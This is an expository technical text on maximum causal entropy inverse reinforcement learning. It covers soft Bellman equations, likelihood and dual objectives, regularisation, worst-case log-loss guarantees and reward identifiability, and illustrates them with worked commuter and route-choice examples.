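Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that the sum can diverge even if every reward is negative. They also noted that if the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps, the best-fitting weights must give a finite sum. But the sum may still diverge for weights the learner tries before reaching those. In the example with one way of waiting, it diverges even at the usual starting point of $\theta = 0$, where the equation becomes $z = 1 + z$. The learner should therefore start with rewards negative enough for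 the sum to converge, and shorten any weight update that would make it diverge.

*Undiscounted recursive path choice models* (Mai and Frejinger, 2022) proves that the recursive logit operator is a contraction under certain assumptions about the parameters. It also shows that the operator is not a contraction for nested recursive logit, a variant in which the temperature can differ from one road to another. A least-squares method for solving the nested model's equations did better than two forms of value iteration on two real datasets.

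### The same equations in reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning uses the soft Bellman equations to find a good policy for a known reward. Soft Q-learning is a version of soft value iteration that learns from experience. After each observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. If each state and action has a separate entry, the contraction makes the estimates converge under the usual conditions, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often. The proof does not cover neural networks, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

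Soft actor-critic is based on soft policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's soft Q values, which include the policy's entropy, and replacing the policy with one proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. The new policy's soft value is at least as high as the old policy's in every state. Soft actor-critic approximates both steps, using one neural network for the soft Q values and another for the policy.

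When both steps are exact, soft policy iteration is Newton's method applied to the equation $V = BV$, so it converges very quickly near the solution. In the example with one way of waiting, two rounds from $V = 0$ give 0.4585, while the exact value is 0.4587. Value iteration reaches 0.408 after two sweeps and takes eight to get as close. But each round of policy iteration requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, which can take much more computation than a sweep.

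## Why is matching features the same as maximum likelihood?

The soft Bellman equations give a policy for any reward weights $\theta$. To find the right weights, the learner can either match the demonstrator's feature expectations or make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. With a linear reward and enough data, both methods give the same answer.

A single choice is enough to see why. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 70% of mornings and the streets on the rest, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the streets. Matching the feature means

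$$\frac{e^\theta}{1+e^\theta} = 0.7 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The average log probability of the commuter's choices is

$$0.7\log\frac{e^\theta}{1+e^\theta} + 0.3\log\frac{1}{1+e^\theta} = 0.7\,\theta - \log(1+e^\theta).$$

Its derivative is 0.7 minus the model's probability of taking the motorway, so it peaks at the same $\theta$. The right-hand side is the commuter's average reward minus the soft value of the choice, and it has the same form in longer problems.

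### The dual function

For a fixed $\theta$, the Lagrangian of the causal entropy problem is $H(\pi) + \theta^\top(\mu(\pi) - \mu(E))$, where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy. The dual function $g(\theta)$ is the largest value that any policy can give it. The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, and that maximum is the soft value at the start, so

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_0(S_0)\big] - \theta^\top \mu(E).$$

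For a policy that matches the features, the Lagrangian equals the policy's entropy, so for every $\theta$, $g(\theta)$ is at least the highest entropy a matching policy can reach. The dual problem is to minimize this upper bound over $\theta$, and under strong duality the minimum equals that highest entropy. For the commuter, $g(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats and $g(0.85) \approx 0.611$ nats, which is the entropy of a 70/30 choice.

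### How the values cancel

Now take the expected log probability of the demonstrator's actions, with step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The soft-optimal policy has $\log \pi_t = Q_t - V_t$, and $Q_t$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected next value. If the demonstrator acts in the environment that the model describes, that expected next value is also the average over the states the demonstrator actually reaches. Writing $V_T = 0$ for the value after the last action, we get

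$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\Big] = \theta^\top\mu(E) + \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\gamma^{t+1} V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) - \gamma^t V_t(S_t)\big)\Big].$$

Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The only value term that remains is $-\mathbb{E}[V_0(S_0)]$, so the right-hand side is $-g(\theta)$. The full log probability of a trajectory also contains the environment's transition probabilities, but these don't depend on $\theta$ and only add a constant. Minimising the dual function is therefore the same problem as maximising the expected log likelihood.

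In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove the equivalence for discounted problems that have no last step. Their printed theorem equates the best log likelihood with the highest entropy. By the paper's own definitions, it should equal minus the highest entropy, as in the commuter's case, where the best log likelihood is −0.611.

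### The gradient and the learning loop

Differentiating the soft maximum gives an average over actions, weighted by the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\Big(\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta V_{t+1}(S') \mid s,a\big]\Big).$$

Unrolling this to the end of the episode gives the feature counts expected from $s$ onwards. The gradient of the expected log likelihood is therefore the demonstrated feature counts minus the predicted ones, $\mu(E) - \mu(\pi_\theta)$, as in the deterministic case. Changing $\theta$ also changes the policy, but this adds nothing to the gradient because the policy already maximises reward plus entropy, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on that sum.

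The whole method is then a loop:

1. Average the demonstrations' discounted feature totals to estimate $\mu(E)$, and pick a starting $\theta$.
2. Run the backward pass to get the soft-optimal policy for $\theta$.
3. Run the forward pass to get $\mu(\pi_\theta)$.
4. Replace $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha\,(\mu(E) - \mu(\pi_\theta))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
5. Go back to step 2 until the gap is small enough.

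For the commuter, starting at $\theta = 0$ with $\alpha = 4$, the loop moves $\theta$ to 0.80 and then 0.84. A step size of 4 is safe from any starting point because the curvature of $\log(1+e^\theta)$ never exceeds 1/4. Larger problems need a similar bound. Alkır and colleagues prove one that justifies a constant step size for the average-reward version in mean-field games, where each of very many agents responds to the behaviour of the crowd.

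### When is the likelihood concave?

The soft value at the start is the maximum over policies of $\theta^\top\mu(\pi) + H(\pi)$. For a fixed policy, this expression is linear in $\theta$ plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex. The expected log likelihood is a linear function minus this convex one, so it is concave, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum. The likelihood may still have flat directions, as in the commute where every route is four miles long.

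But this argument concerns the expected log likelihood. For one recorded trajectory the values don't quite cancel:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(S') \mid s_t,a_t\big] - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

The last sum adds up the gaps between the expected value after each action and the value of the state that actually followed. In a deterministic environment every gap is zero, so the likelihood is concave for any number of demonstrations, even if they start in different states. In a random environment the gaps average out only over many demonstrations. With fewer, the sum is a difference of convex functions, which may not be concave.

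Suppose the motorway has no reward and no later choices. The streets lead past a café, but half the time a diversion avoids it. A commuter who passes the café can stop, for a reward of $\theta$, or drive on, for a reward of zero. We have a record of one morning, when the commuter took the streets and met the diversion.

| $\theta$ | Log probability of the observed action | Demonstrated reward minus soft $V$ |
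|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| 0 | −0.53 | −0.88 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −2.13 |

The middle column isn't concave, since its value at 0 lies below the average of the other two values. The two objectives also favour opposite changes in $\theta$. Choosing a road that might pass the café is some evidence of liking the café, so the log probability keeps rising with $\theta$. The dual objective depends only on the number of stops, which is zero, so optimizing it sends $\theta$ towards minus infinity. Over hundreds of mornings, about half the street trips would pass the café and the two objectives would nearly agree.

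Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the dual problem is convex on any dataset, while maximising the action likelihood is in general not convex. They consider it unclear whether the latter is computationally tractable in random environments. However, using the dual means interpreting the diversion, which was bad luck, as a result of the commuter's preferences.

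The difference between the two objectives is easy to miss. In their 2010 pseudocode, Ziebart and colleagues label the gap in feature counts as the gradient of the observed actions' log likelihood, which is exact only if the sampled transitions match the model. Gleave and Toyer note that their own proof needs the demonstrator's true distribution, and they consider a large dataset a reasonable approximation to it.

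### The discounted likelihood

The cancellation also depends on weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma < 1$, the weighted sum of log probabilities is not the log of a proper probability. At step 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$, an action with probability 0.5 counts as $0.5^{0.35} \approx 0.785$, so two such actions add up to 1.57 instead of 1.

If we use the ordinary unweighted likelihood with a policy that discounts, each state visited after the start adds a term $-(1-\gamma)V_t(s_t)$. These terms are concave, so the expected likelihood stays concave, but maximising it no longer matches the feature expectations in general. If the demonstrator really follows the model, the true weights maximise both the discounted and unweighted likelihoods in expectation. The choice between them matters when the model is wrong, because the discounted likelihood gives more weight to fitting early actions.

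Randomness affects the discounted and undiscounted versions in the same way. When the policy has an infinite horizon but the recordings stop after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T V(s_T)$ is also left over. This is why *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the equivalence to long trajectories and linear rewards.

### When the features cannot be matched

The commuter found the bridge open on seven mornings out of ten, but under the model the chance was 50%. If we give open and closed bridges weights of $c$ and $-c$, the demonstrated reward averages $0.4c$, while the bridge route's expected reward under the model stays at zero. The dual objective, demonstrated reward minus soft $V$, therefore grows without limit as $c$ increases, so here it can't be a log likelihood, which is never above zero for discrete actions.

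Allowing some slack fixes this. Suppose the policy only has to match feature $j$ to within $\epsilon_j$. The constraint becomes two inequalities, one for overshooting and one for undershooting, and each gets a non-negative multiplier. The weight $\theta_j$ is the difference between the two multipliers, and the slack adds $\epsilon_j$ times their sum to the dual. Lowering both by the same amount leaves $\theta_j$ unchanged and reduces the cost, so at the optimum at most one is positive and their sum is $|\theta_j|$. The learner then solves

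$$\max_\theta\; \theta^\top\mu(E) - \mathbb{E}[V_0(S_0)] - \sum_j \epsilon_j |\theta_j|.$$

This penalty comes from Dudík and Schapire's 2006 result on ordinary maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues noted extends to the causal form. For the commuter who takes the motorway 70% of the time, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the weight from 0.85 to 0.41, and a tolerance of 0.2 or more makes it exactly zero. In the bridge example, the tolerance must be at least 0.2 because no policy comes closer than that to the recorded averages.

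We can also allow any mismatch $\xi$ but subtract $\|\xi\|^2/(2\lambda)$ from the entropy. The dual penalty is then $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and the solution leaves a gap of $\lambda\theta$ between demonstrated and predicted features. If a commuter took the motorway on all ten recorded mornings, the motorway's weight would be infinite without regularisation. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight is 1.63 and the predicted probability of the motorway is 84%. Both penalties keep the problem concave and correspond to Bayesian priors that favour small weights.

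### What survives with a non-linear reward

Nothing in the likelihood requires the reward to be linear. If $r_\theta$ is any differentiable function of its parameters, such as a neural network, the values cancel as before and the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(S_t,A_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(S_t,A_t)\Big].$$

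The learning loop therefore stays the same, with $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ in place of the features. But there is no fixed set of features to match, so the argument that the policy has the highest entropy among all matching policies no longer applies.

A non-linear reward can also make the likelihood non-concave. Suppose the reward for the motorway is $\theta^2$ instead of $\theta$. The 70% commuter's likelihood then has two equal peaks, at $\theta \approx \pm 0.92$, with a local minimum at zero. The gradient vanishes there, so a learner that starts at zero never moves. Gleave and Toyer nevertheless report that non-linear rewards appear to work well in practice.

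### Learning the reward and the policy together

The standard loop solves a full planning problem before every change to $\theta$. Zeng and colleagues instead run one round of soft policy iteration, then take one gradient step using one demonstrated trajectory and one sampled from the current policy. Each round of policy iteration shrinks the error in the soft Q values by a factor of $\gamma$, and a small step in $\theta$ adds only a small new error, so the policy can keep up with a slowly changing reward.

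If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, the average error in the policy's log probabilities and the average squared gradient both provably shrink as $K^{-1/2}$. Halving these bounds takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with $\theta$, and that the learner can compute exact soft Q values. The method converges to the global optimum if the reward is linear, but otherwise it is only guaranteed to converge to a point where the gradient is zero. The practical implementation replaces the exact values with a few steps of soft actor-critic, which the proof doesn't cover.

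Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, object that a learner without a model has no access to exact values or infinitely long sampled trajectories. Their algorithm stops each simulated run with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. On average, the undiscounted total over such a run equals the correct discounted total, so finite runs suffice.

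For finite problems with linear rewards and bounded weights, these methods need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within $\epsilon$ of soft-optimal. If no reward in the class fits the demonstrator, the unavoidable misfit adds to $\epsilon$. Learning a policy within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples. These results require a simulator that can start from any state and action, and policies that visit the relevant states often enough.

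*BiCQL-ML* (2025) works offline and claims convergence to a unique solution when rewards are bounded and vary smoothly. Uniqueness is a strong claim, because redundant features alone can make many values of $\theta$ fit equally well.

More computation can't make up for too few demonstrations. With linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the dual method's squared error in $\theta$, weighted by the curvature of the objective, falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the model's falls at the same rate. The result holds even if no reward in the class fits the demonstrator exactly. Earlier bounds fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 70% commuter, 100 mornings give a standard error of about 0.22 on a weight of 0.85, and 400 mornings give 0.11.

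*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the single-loop approach to rewards given by two-layer neural networks and does not require exact soft Q values. Its bound has one term that shrinks only as $K^{-1/8}$, so halving that term takes 256 times as many rounds, and another that disappears only as the network becomes infinitely wide. In that limit the network behaves like a linear function of its weights near their starting values, which restores approximate concavity and a guarantee of global optimality.

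They equate the likelihood of a finite dataset with the dual objective, but by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result, this is justified only if transitions are deterministic. The reward networks in their experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the theory for very wide networks doesn't directly explain the networks' performance.

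## What does the method guarantee about prediction?

Maximum entropy limits how badly the fitted model can predict any demonstrator with the recorded feature expectations, even one who chooses very differently from the model. The likelihood argument identifies the weights that best fit the demonstrations, but it doesn't provide this limit.

The limit concerns log loss, a standard score for probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives the actual outcome $x$ a probability of $q(x)$, the loss is $-\log q(x)$. This is 0.693 nats for a probability of one half, 4.6 nats for 1%, and infinite for zero. When outcomes follow $p$, the expected loss is $H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. The best forecast is therefore $p$ itself, and its expected loss is still $H(p)$.

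### A game against an adversary

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe prediction as a game. A predictor announces a distribution $q$. An adversary then picks the true distribution from $\Gamma$, the set of distributions with the known feature expectations, to maximize the expected log loss. The predictor's best choice is the maximum entropy distribution in $\Gamma$, a result they trace to Topsøe in 1979.

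For the driver with three routes who averages half a left turn, every permitted distribution lies between an even split over the first two routes and a 75/25 split over the first and third. The table gives the expected loss, in nats, of five forecasts.

| Forecast for 0, 1 and 2 left turns | True split 50/50/0 | True split 61.6/26.8/11.6 | True split 75/0/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 (maximum entropy) | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
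| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.757 | 0.961 | 1.197 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.330 | 1.023 | 0.670 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

Some forecasts beat maximum entropy against a particular driver, but each of them does worse against another. The maximum entropy forecast loses 0.901 nats whichever permitted distribution is true. This follows from its exponential form. The log of an exponential is linear in the features, so for every $P$ in $\Gamma$,

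$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[-\log P^*(\tau)\big] = \log Z(\theta) - \theta^\top \mathbb{E}_P[f(\tau)] = \log Z(\theta) - \theta^\top \mu(E) = H(P^*).$$

In the example, the log losses for the three routes are 0.484, 1.318 and 2.152 nats, so each left turn adds 0.834 nats. The average log loss therefore depends only on the average number of left turns, which the adversary can't change.

No other forecast has a lower worst-case loss, because the adversary can always choose $P^*$ as the truth, and against $P^*$ any other forecast has a loss of $H(P^*)$ plus a positive KL divergence. Accordingly, no entry in the middle column of the table is below 0.901. The predictor may announce a distribution outside $\Gamma$, as the uniform forecaster does, but this can't bring the worst-case loss below $H(P^*)$.

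Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* that the guarantee also applies to betting. Suppose a bookmaker pays three times the stake on whichever route the driver takes. For every permitted driver, a gambler who divides all their money among the routes according to the maximum entropy distribution has an expected growth of 0.285 doublings per trip, or about one every three and a half trips, whereas a gambler who divides it equally only breaks even.

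The guarantee limits the forecaster's loss but does not ensure an accurate forecast. Someone who knew that the driver splits trips evenly between the first two routes would lose 0.693 nats, and the maximum entropy forecaster loses 0.208 nats more. For the 75/25 driver, this excess is 0.339 nats. Grünwald and Dawid also analyse the game in which the adversary maximises the excess instead of the loss. In our example, the best forecast in that game gives the third route a probability of 13.7% instead of 11.6%, and the largest excess falls to 0.274 nats.

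Grünwald and Dawid's theorem justifies maximum entropy only for someone who already accepts that one should prepare for the worst case, an approach they warn has problems. They neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, but they note that it can conflict with Bayesian updating and that their more general theory does not remove the conflict.

### Predicting one action at a time

In a random environment, a forecaster has to predict each action from the states and actions so far. Chen and Ziebart, in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, call the total of these step-by-step losses the causal log loss. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues extended the guarantee to it. The maximum causal entropy policy solves

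$$\min_{\hat\pi}\; \max_{\pi \in \Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \hat\pi_t(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1})\Big],$$

where $\Gamma$ now contains every policy that has the demonstrator's feature expectations under the known transition probabilities. The formula printed in 2010 lacks the minus sign, but the 2011 version for games includes it.

The proof again has two steps. First, we sum the soft-optimal policy's losses. The later soft values cancel in expectation, as they did in the likelihood, for any policy that acts under the modelled transitions, not just the demonstrator's. This leaves $\mathbb{E}[V_0(S_0)] - \theta^\top\mu(E)$, which is the same for every policy in $\Gamma$ and equals the highest causal entropy. Second, we let the adversary play the soft-optimal policy. Any other forecast then has an expected loss equal to that causal entropy plus the expected KL divergences at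 the states the agent visits.

Chen and Ziebart use a shorter argument. Under strong duality, it doesn't matter whether the predictor or the adversary moves first. If the predictor moves second, its best forecast copies the true policy, and its loss equals that policy's causal entropy. The adversary therefore picks the policy with the most causal entropy.

For a commuter who stops at the café on one morning in four, the model predicts taking the streets on 62.5% of mornings and stopping on 40% of those trips. Its expected loss is 1.082 nats a morning. The loss is the same whether the commuter always takes the streets and stops a quarter of the time, or takes the streets on only a quarter of mornings and stops every time.

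The agent doesn't have to see the full state. Ziebart and colleagues simulated a mechanic who tests and replaces car parts without knowing which ones have failed. The features were the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a Markov model based on past frequencies, even when trained on a tenth as much data. But it used the exact fault probabilities of the simulated cars, which a model of a real mechanic would have to estimate.

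### Why the other entropies fail

Joint and conditional entropy belong to different forecasting tasks, so maximising them doesn't protect a forecaster who must predict actions from the past alone.

Joint entropy suits a forecaster who is scored on the environment's outcomes as well as the agent's actions. In the earlier example with zero rewards, maximising trajectory entropy gives a probability of 2/3 to action A, which has two equally likely outcomes, and 1/3 to action B, which has only one. The loss on the action and its outcome together is then 1.099 nats for either action. If only the action is scored, the loss is 0.405 nats for A but still 1.099 for B. When the agent always takes B, this forecaster's loss is therefore higher than the 0.693 nats it would have had by giving each action equal probability.

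Conditional entropy suits a forecaster who sees the later states before predicting the earlier actions. When one road leads to the northern junction and two lead to the southern one, maximizing conditional entropy gives the northern road a probability of zero. Averaging over the junctions to predict the commuter's choice in advance leaves that probability at zero, so the log loss is infinite if the commuter takes the northern road. The causal forecast gives each road a probability of one third, and its log loss is 1.099 whichever road the commuter takes.

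The 2008 formula, which also averages out the future, fails for a related reason. Suppose the only feature is the return of the trip, which is 1 for the motorway and, for the bridge route, 3 if the bridge is open and −3 if it is closed. The recorded average is 0.731. The bridge route averages zero, so the commuter must be taking the motorway on 73.1% of mornings. The causal model predicts this frequency and has a log loss of 0.582 nats. The 2008 formula matches the average return partly by overstating how often the bridge is open, so it gives the motorway a probability of only 51% and has a log loss of 0.684 nats.

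### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the inferred reward is right. Different rewards can give identical forecasts, as in the commute where every route is four miles long, and they then have the same guaranteed loss. But the guarantee holds even if people don't choose options with probability proportional to exponentiated value, as with the driver who never uses the third route.

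It does require accurate feature expectations. If the true expectations are $\mu'$ instead of the estimated $\mu(E)$, the expected loss becomes

$$H(P^*) + \theta^\top\big(\mu(E) - \mu'\big).$$

If the driver's true average is 0.7 left turns instead of 0.5, the loss rises from 0.901 to 1.068. If the sample contains no left turns, the fitted weight is minus infinity, and the loss becomes infinite the first time the driver turns left.

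Allowing a tolerance restores a slightly weaker guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.1 around the recorded average of 0.5, the forecast's loss is at most 0.975 nats for any driver whose true average is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the true average is exactly 0.5, the loss is 0.911 nats, which is 0.01 more than without the tolerance. Chen and Ziebart suggest setting the tolerance according to the sample size. They also warn that matching too many features with little data leads to overfitting, and that matching too few produces poor forecasts.

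Noisy observations also cause errors in the averages. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends MCE IRL to such data and tests the extension on a toy problem. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden data and refitting the model.

Wrong transition probabilities can do more damage. Suppose the bridge is open half the time but the model assumes 60%. The bridge route then has an average return of 0.6 in the model, so matching the recorded average of 0.731 requires the commuter to take the motorway on only 33% of mornings. The calculated guarantee is 0.63 nats, but the actual loss is 0.92 nats, worse than tossing a coin. The fit would not reveal the mistake, because no tolerance on the averages was exceeded.

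Chen and Ziebart reverse the problem and estimate unknown dynamics under a known control policy, with the same kind of guarantee, but one of the two processes still has to be known. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn rewards without known dynamics and report better results than earlier IRL methods after changing the dynamics or structure of the test environment. They measure how well the learned behaviour performs, not worst-case log loss.

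The guarantee does not hold in a new environment because nobody has recorded the demonstrator's feature expectations there. It does hold for new taxi trips with the same mix of origins and destinations, but only on average, not for each trip. A forecast for another city depends on the assumption that the drivers' reward weights also apply there.

The known facts can be something other than feature averages. In a 2011 paper, Ziebart and colleagues assume that the players of a game are in a correlated equilibrium, where no player gains by departing from the action that a shared signal recommends. In the game of Chicken, two drivers each choose whether to stay on course or swerve. The paper lists four equilibria for this game, and only the maximum entropy one gives a crash a positive probability. Predicting with any of the other three could give an infinite log loss if the players were actually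 following a different equilibrium.

### Changing the loss

Log loss suits data compression and betting, but for imitation, the distance from a path may matter more. Grünwald and Dawid generalise their theorem by defining an entropy for each loss as the smallest expected loss achievable when the true distribution is known. Under broad conditions, maximising that entropy again gives the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

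For example, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting the chosen route as 1 and the others as 0. Under this score, the best forecast for the three routes is 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083, with probabilities that fall by a constant amount per left turn instead of a constant factor. Its expected score is 0.542 for every permitted driver, while the Shannon forecast's can be as bad as 0.581. If the forecaster only has to name one route, naming the one without left turns is wrong at most half the time, and no other rule guarantees a lower error rate.

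*Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) extends the Brier result to sequences of actions. Its policy can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero, which is much less risky under the Brier score than under log loss because the Brier score is never infinite. The printed theorem applies the feature constraint to the predictor, but the argument works only if the constraint applies to the adversary.

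*Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* allows any loss that adds up over pairs of states, such as the distance between the imitator and the demonstrator. The imitator may have different abilities from the demonstrator, as long as the dynamics of both are known. The learner picks a policy for the imitator, and the adversary picks a demonstrator policy that matches the recorded features. If the true policy satisfies the constraints with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the expected loss exceeds the value of the game with probability at most $\alpha$.

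They tested the method on simulated robots crossing a grid, including robots that slipped more often than the demonstrator or had to go around obstacles that the demonstrator could ignore. In every setting, its paths were closer to the demonstrator's than those from maximum margin planning. The method also learned to pan a camera from recordings of a human operator at high school basketball games, with lower squared and absolute errors than several regression models on 23 withheld sequences. Neither experiment included MCE IRL, so the results don't show how much worse an imitator does under a distance measure if its policy was designed for log loss.

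## Which rewards can be recovered?

Maximum causal entropy selects a single policy, but infinitely many rewards produce that policy. Even a learner that knew the demonstrator's exact action probabilities couldn't tell these rewards apart. They can lead to different behaviour if the environment changes.

### Running the soft Bellman equations backwards

The soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $Q$ is the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives the inverse soft Bellman relation:

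$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that $V$ can be any function of the state. In a finite MDP with $\gamma < 1$, given a policy that gives every action a positive probability, for each choice of $V$ there is exactly one reward with that policy as its soft-optimal policy and $V$ as its soft value. The reward above gives $Q = \log \pi + V$, and the log-sum-exp of this $Q$ over actions is $V$ because the probabilities add up to 1. So $V$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

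With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the reward consists of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ numbers. The policy has only $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. Setting these free numbers to zero gives the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which always fits the policy but contains no information beyond it.

If two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy and have soft values $V$ and $V + u$, they differ by $u(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')]$. This difference is a form of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state, here $-u$. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal in ordinary reinforcement learning. For soft-optimal behaviour in a fixed environment, potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity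 in $r(s,a)$. When $u$ is constant, it adds the same constant to every reward.

### A deposit on a bicycle

Suppose a commuter either has a hired bicycle or doesn't. Each day they toss a fair coin to decide whether to leave things as they are or switch, by hiring a bicycle or returning it. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives two rewards that both produce this policy, and what each predicts after a fault in the return machine.

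| State and action | First reward | Second reward | After the fault, first reward | After the fault, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 17% |
| No bicycle, hire | 0 | −1.8 | 50% | 83% |
| Bicycle, keep | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 14% |
| Bicycle, return | 0 | 2 | 50% | 86% |

The second reward works like a deposit. Hiring costs 1.8 today, and a refund of 2 tomorrow is worth 1.8 today. Keeping the bicycle delays the refund, and the reward of 0.2 makes up for the delay. The soft value is 6.93 in both states under the first reward. Under the second, it is 6.93 without a bicycle and 8.93 with one, so $u$ is 0 and 2 respectively.

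Suppose the machine starts paying refunds without taking the bicycle back. The rewards for each state and action are unchanged, but returning a bicycle no longer leads to the state without one. Under the first reward, the commuter still chooses between actions at random with equal probability. Under the second, they can collect a refund every day, so they usually hire a bicycle and then keep trying to return it.

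The outcome would be different if the refund depended on the machine taking the bicycle. If the second reward is written as $u(s) - \gamma u(s')$, where $s'$ is the state that actually follows, a failed return is worth $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$, the same as keeping the bicycle. The commuter would then be equally likely to return or keep the bicycle after the fault too. Demonstrations from before the fault can't show which version is right, because no return had failed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) calls this kind of ambiguity S′-redistribution. It covers any change to a reward $R(s,a,s')$ that preserves its average for each state and action, including arbitrary changes for transitions that never happen.

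### Perfect demonstrators reveal less

If an optimal commuter always takes one of two roads, we learn only that the other is no better. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action fits any deterministic policy. With a soft-optimal commuter, we can infer how much worse the other road is from how often they take it. A 99/1 split, for example, means a gap of 4.6 in soft Q value.

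Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by which rewards each cannot distinguish. This ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same answer to the question at hand. A soft-optimal policy, for example, is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, since neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution changes which policies are optimal there. The learner can therefore do better than a noisy demonstrator without knowing the true reward. However, an optimal policy is not enough to find a soft-optimal one, because it doesn't determine how often a soft-optimal agent would take each inferior action.

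### Two demonstrators with the same reward

A second demonstrator can narrow the set if they share the first one's reward but have a different discount factor or environment. Each policy gives its own inverse relation, and both must produce the same reward:

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s') \mid s,a] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s') \mid s,a].$$

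These are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ linear equations in $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if

$$u_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[u_1(s') \mid s,a] = u_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[u_2(s') \mid s,a] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $u_1$ or $u_2$ is constant. If both demonstrators are soft-optimal at a known temperature and the pair is value-distinguishing, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if a different potential in each environment can make the two shaped rewards identical.

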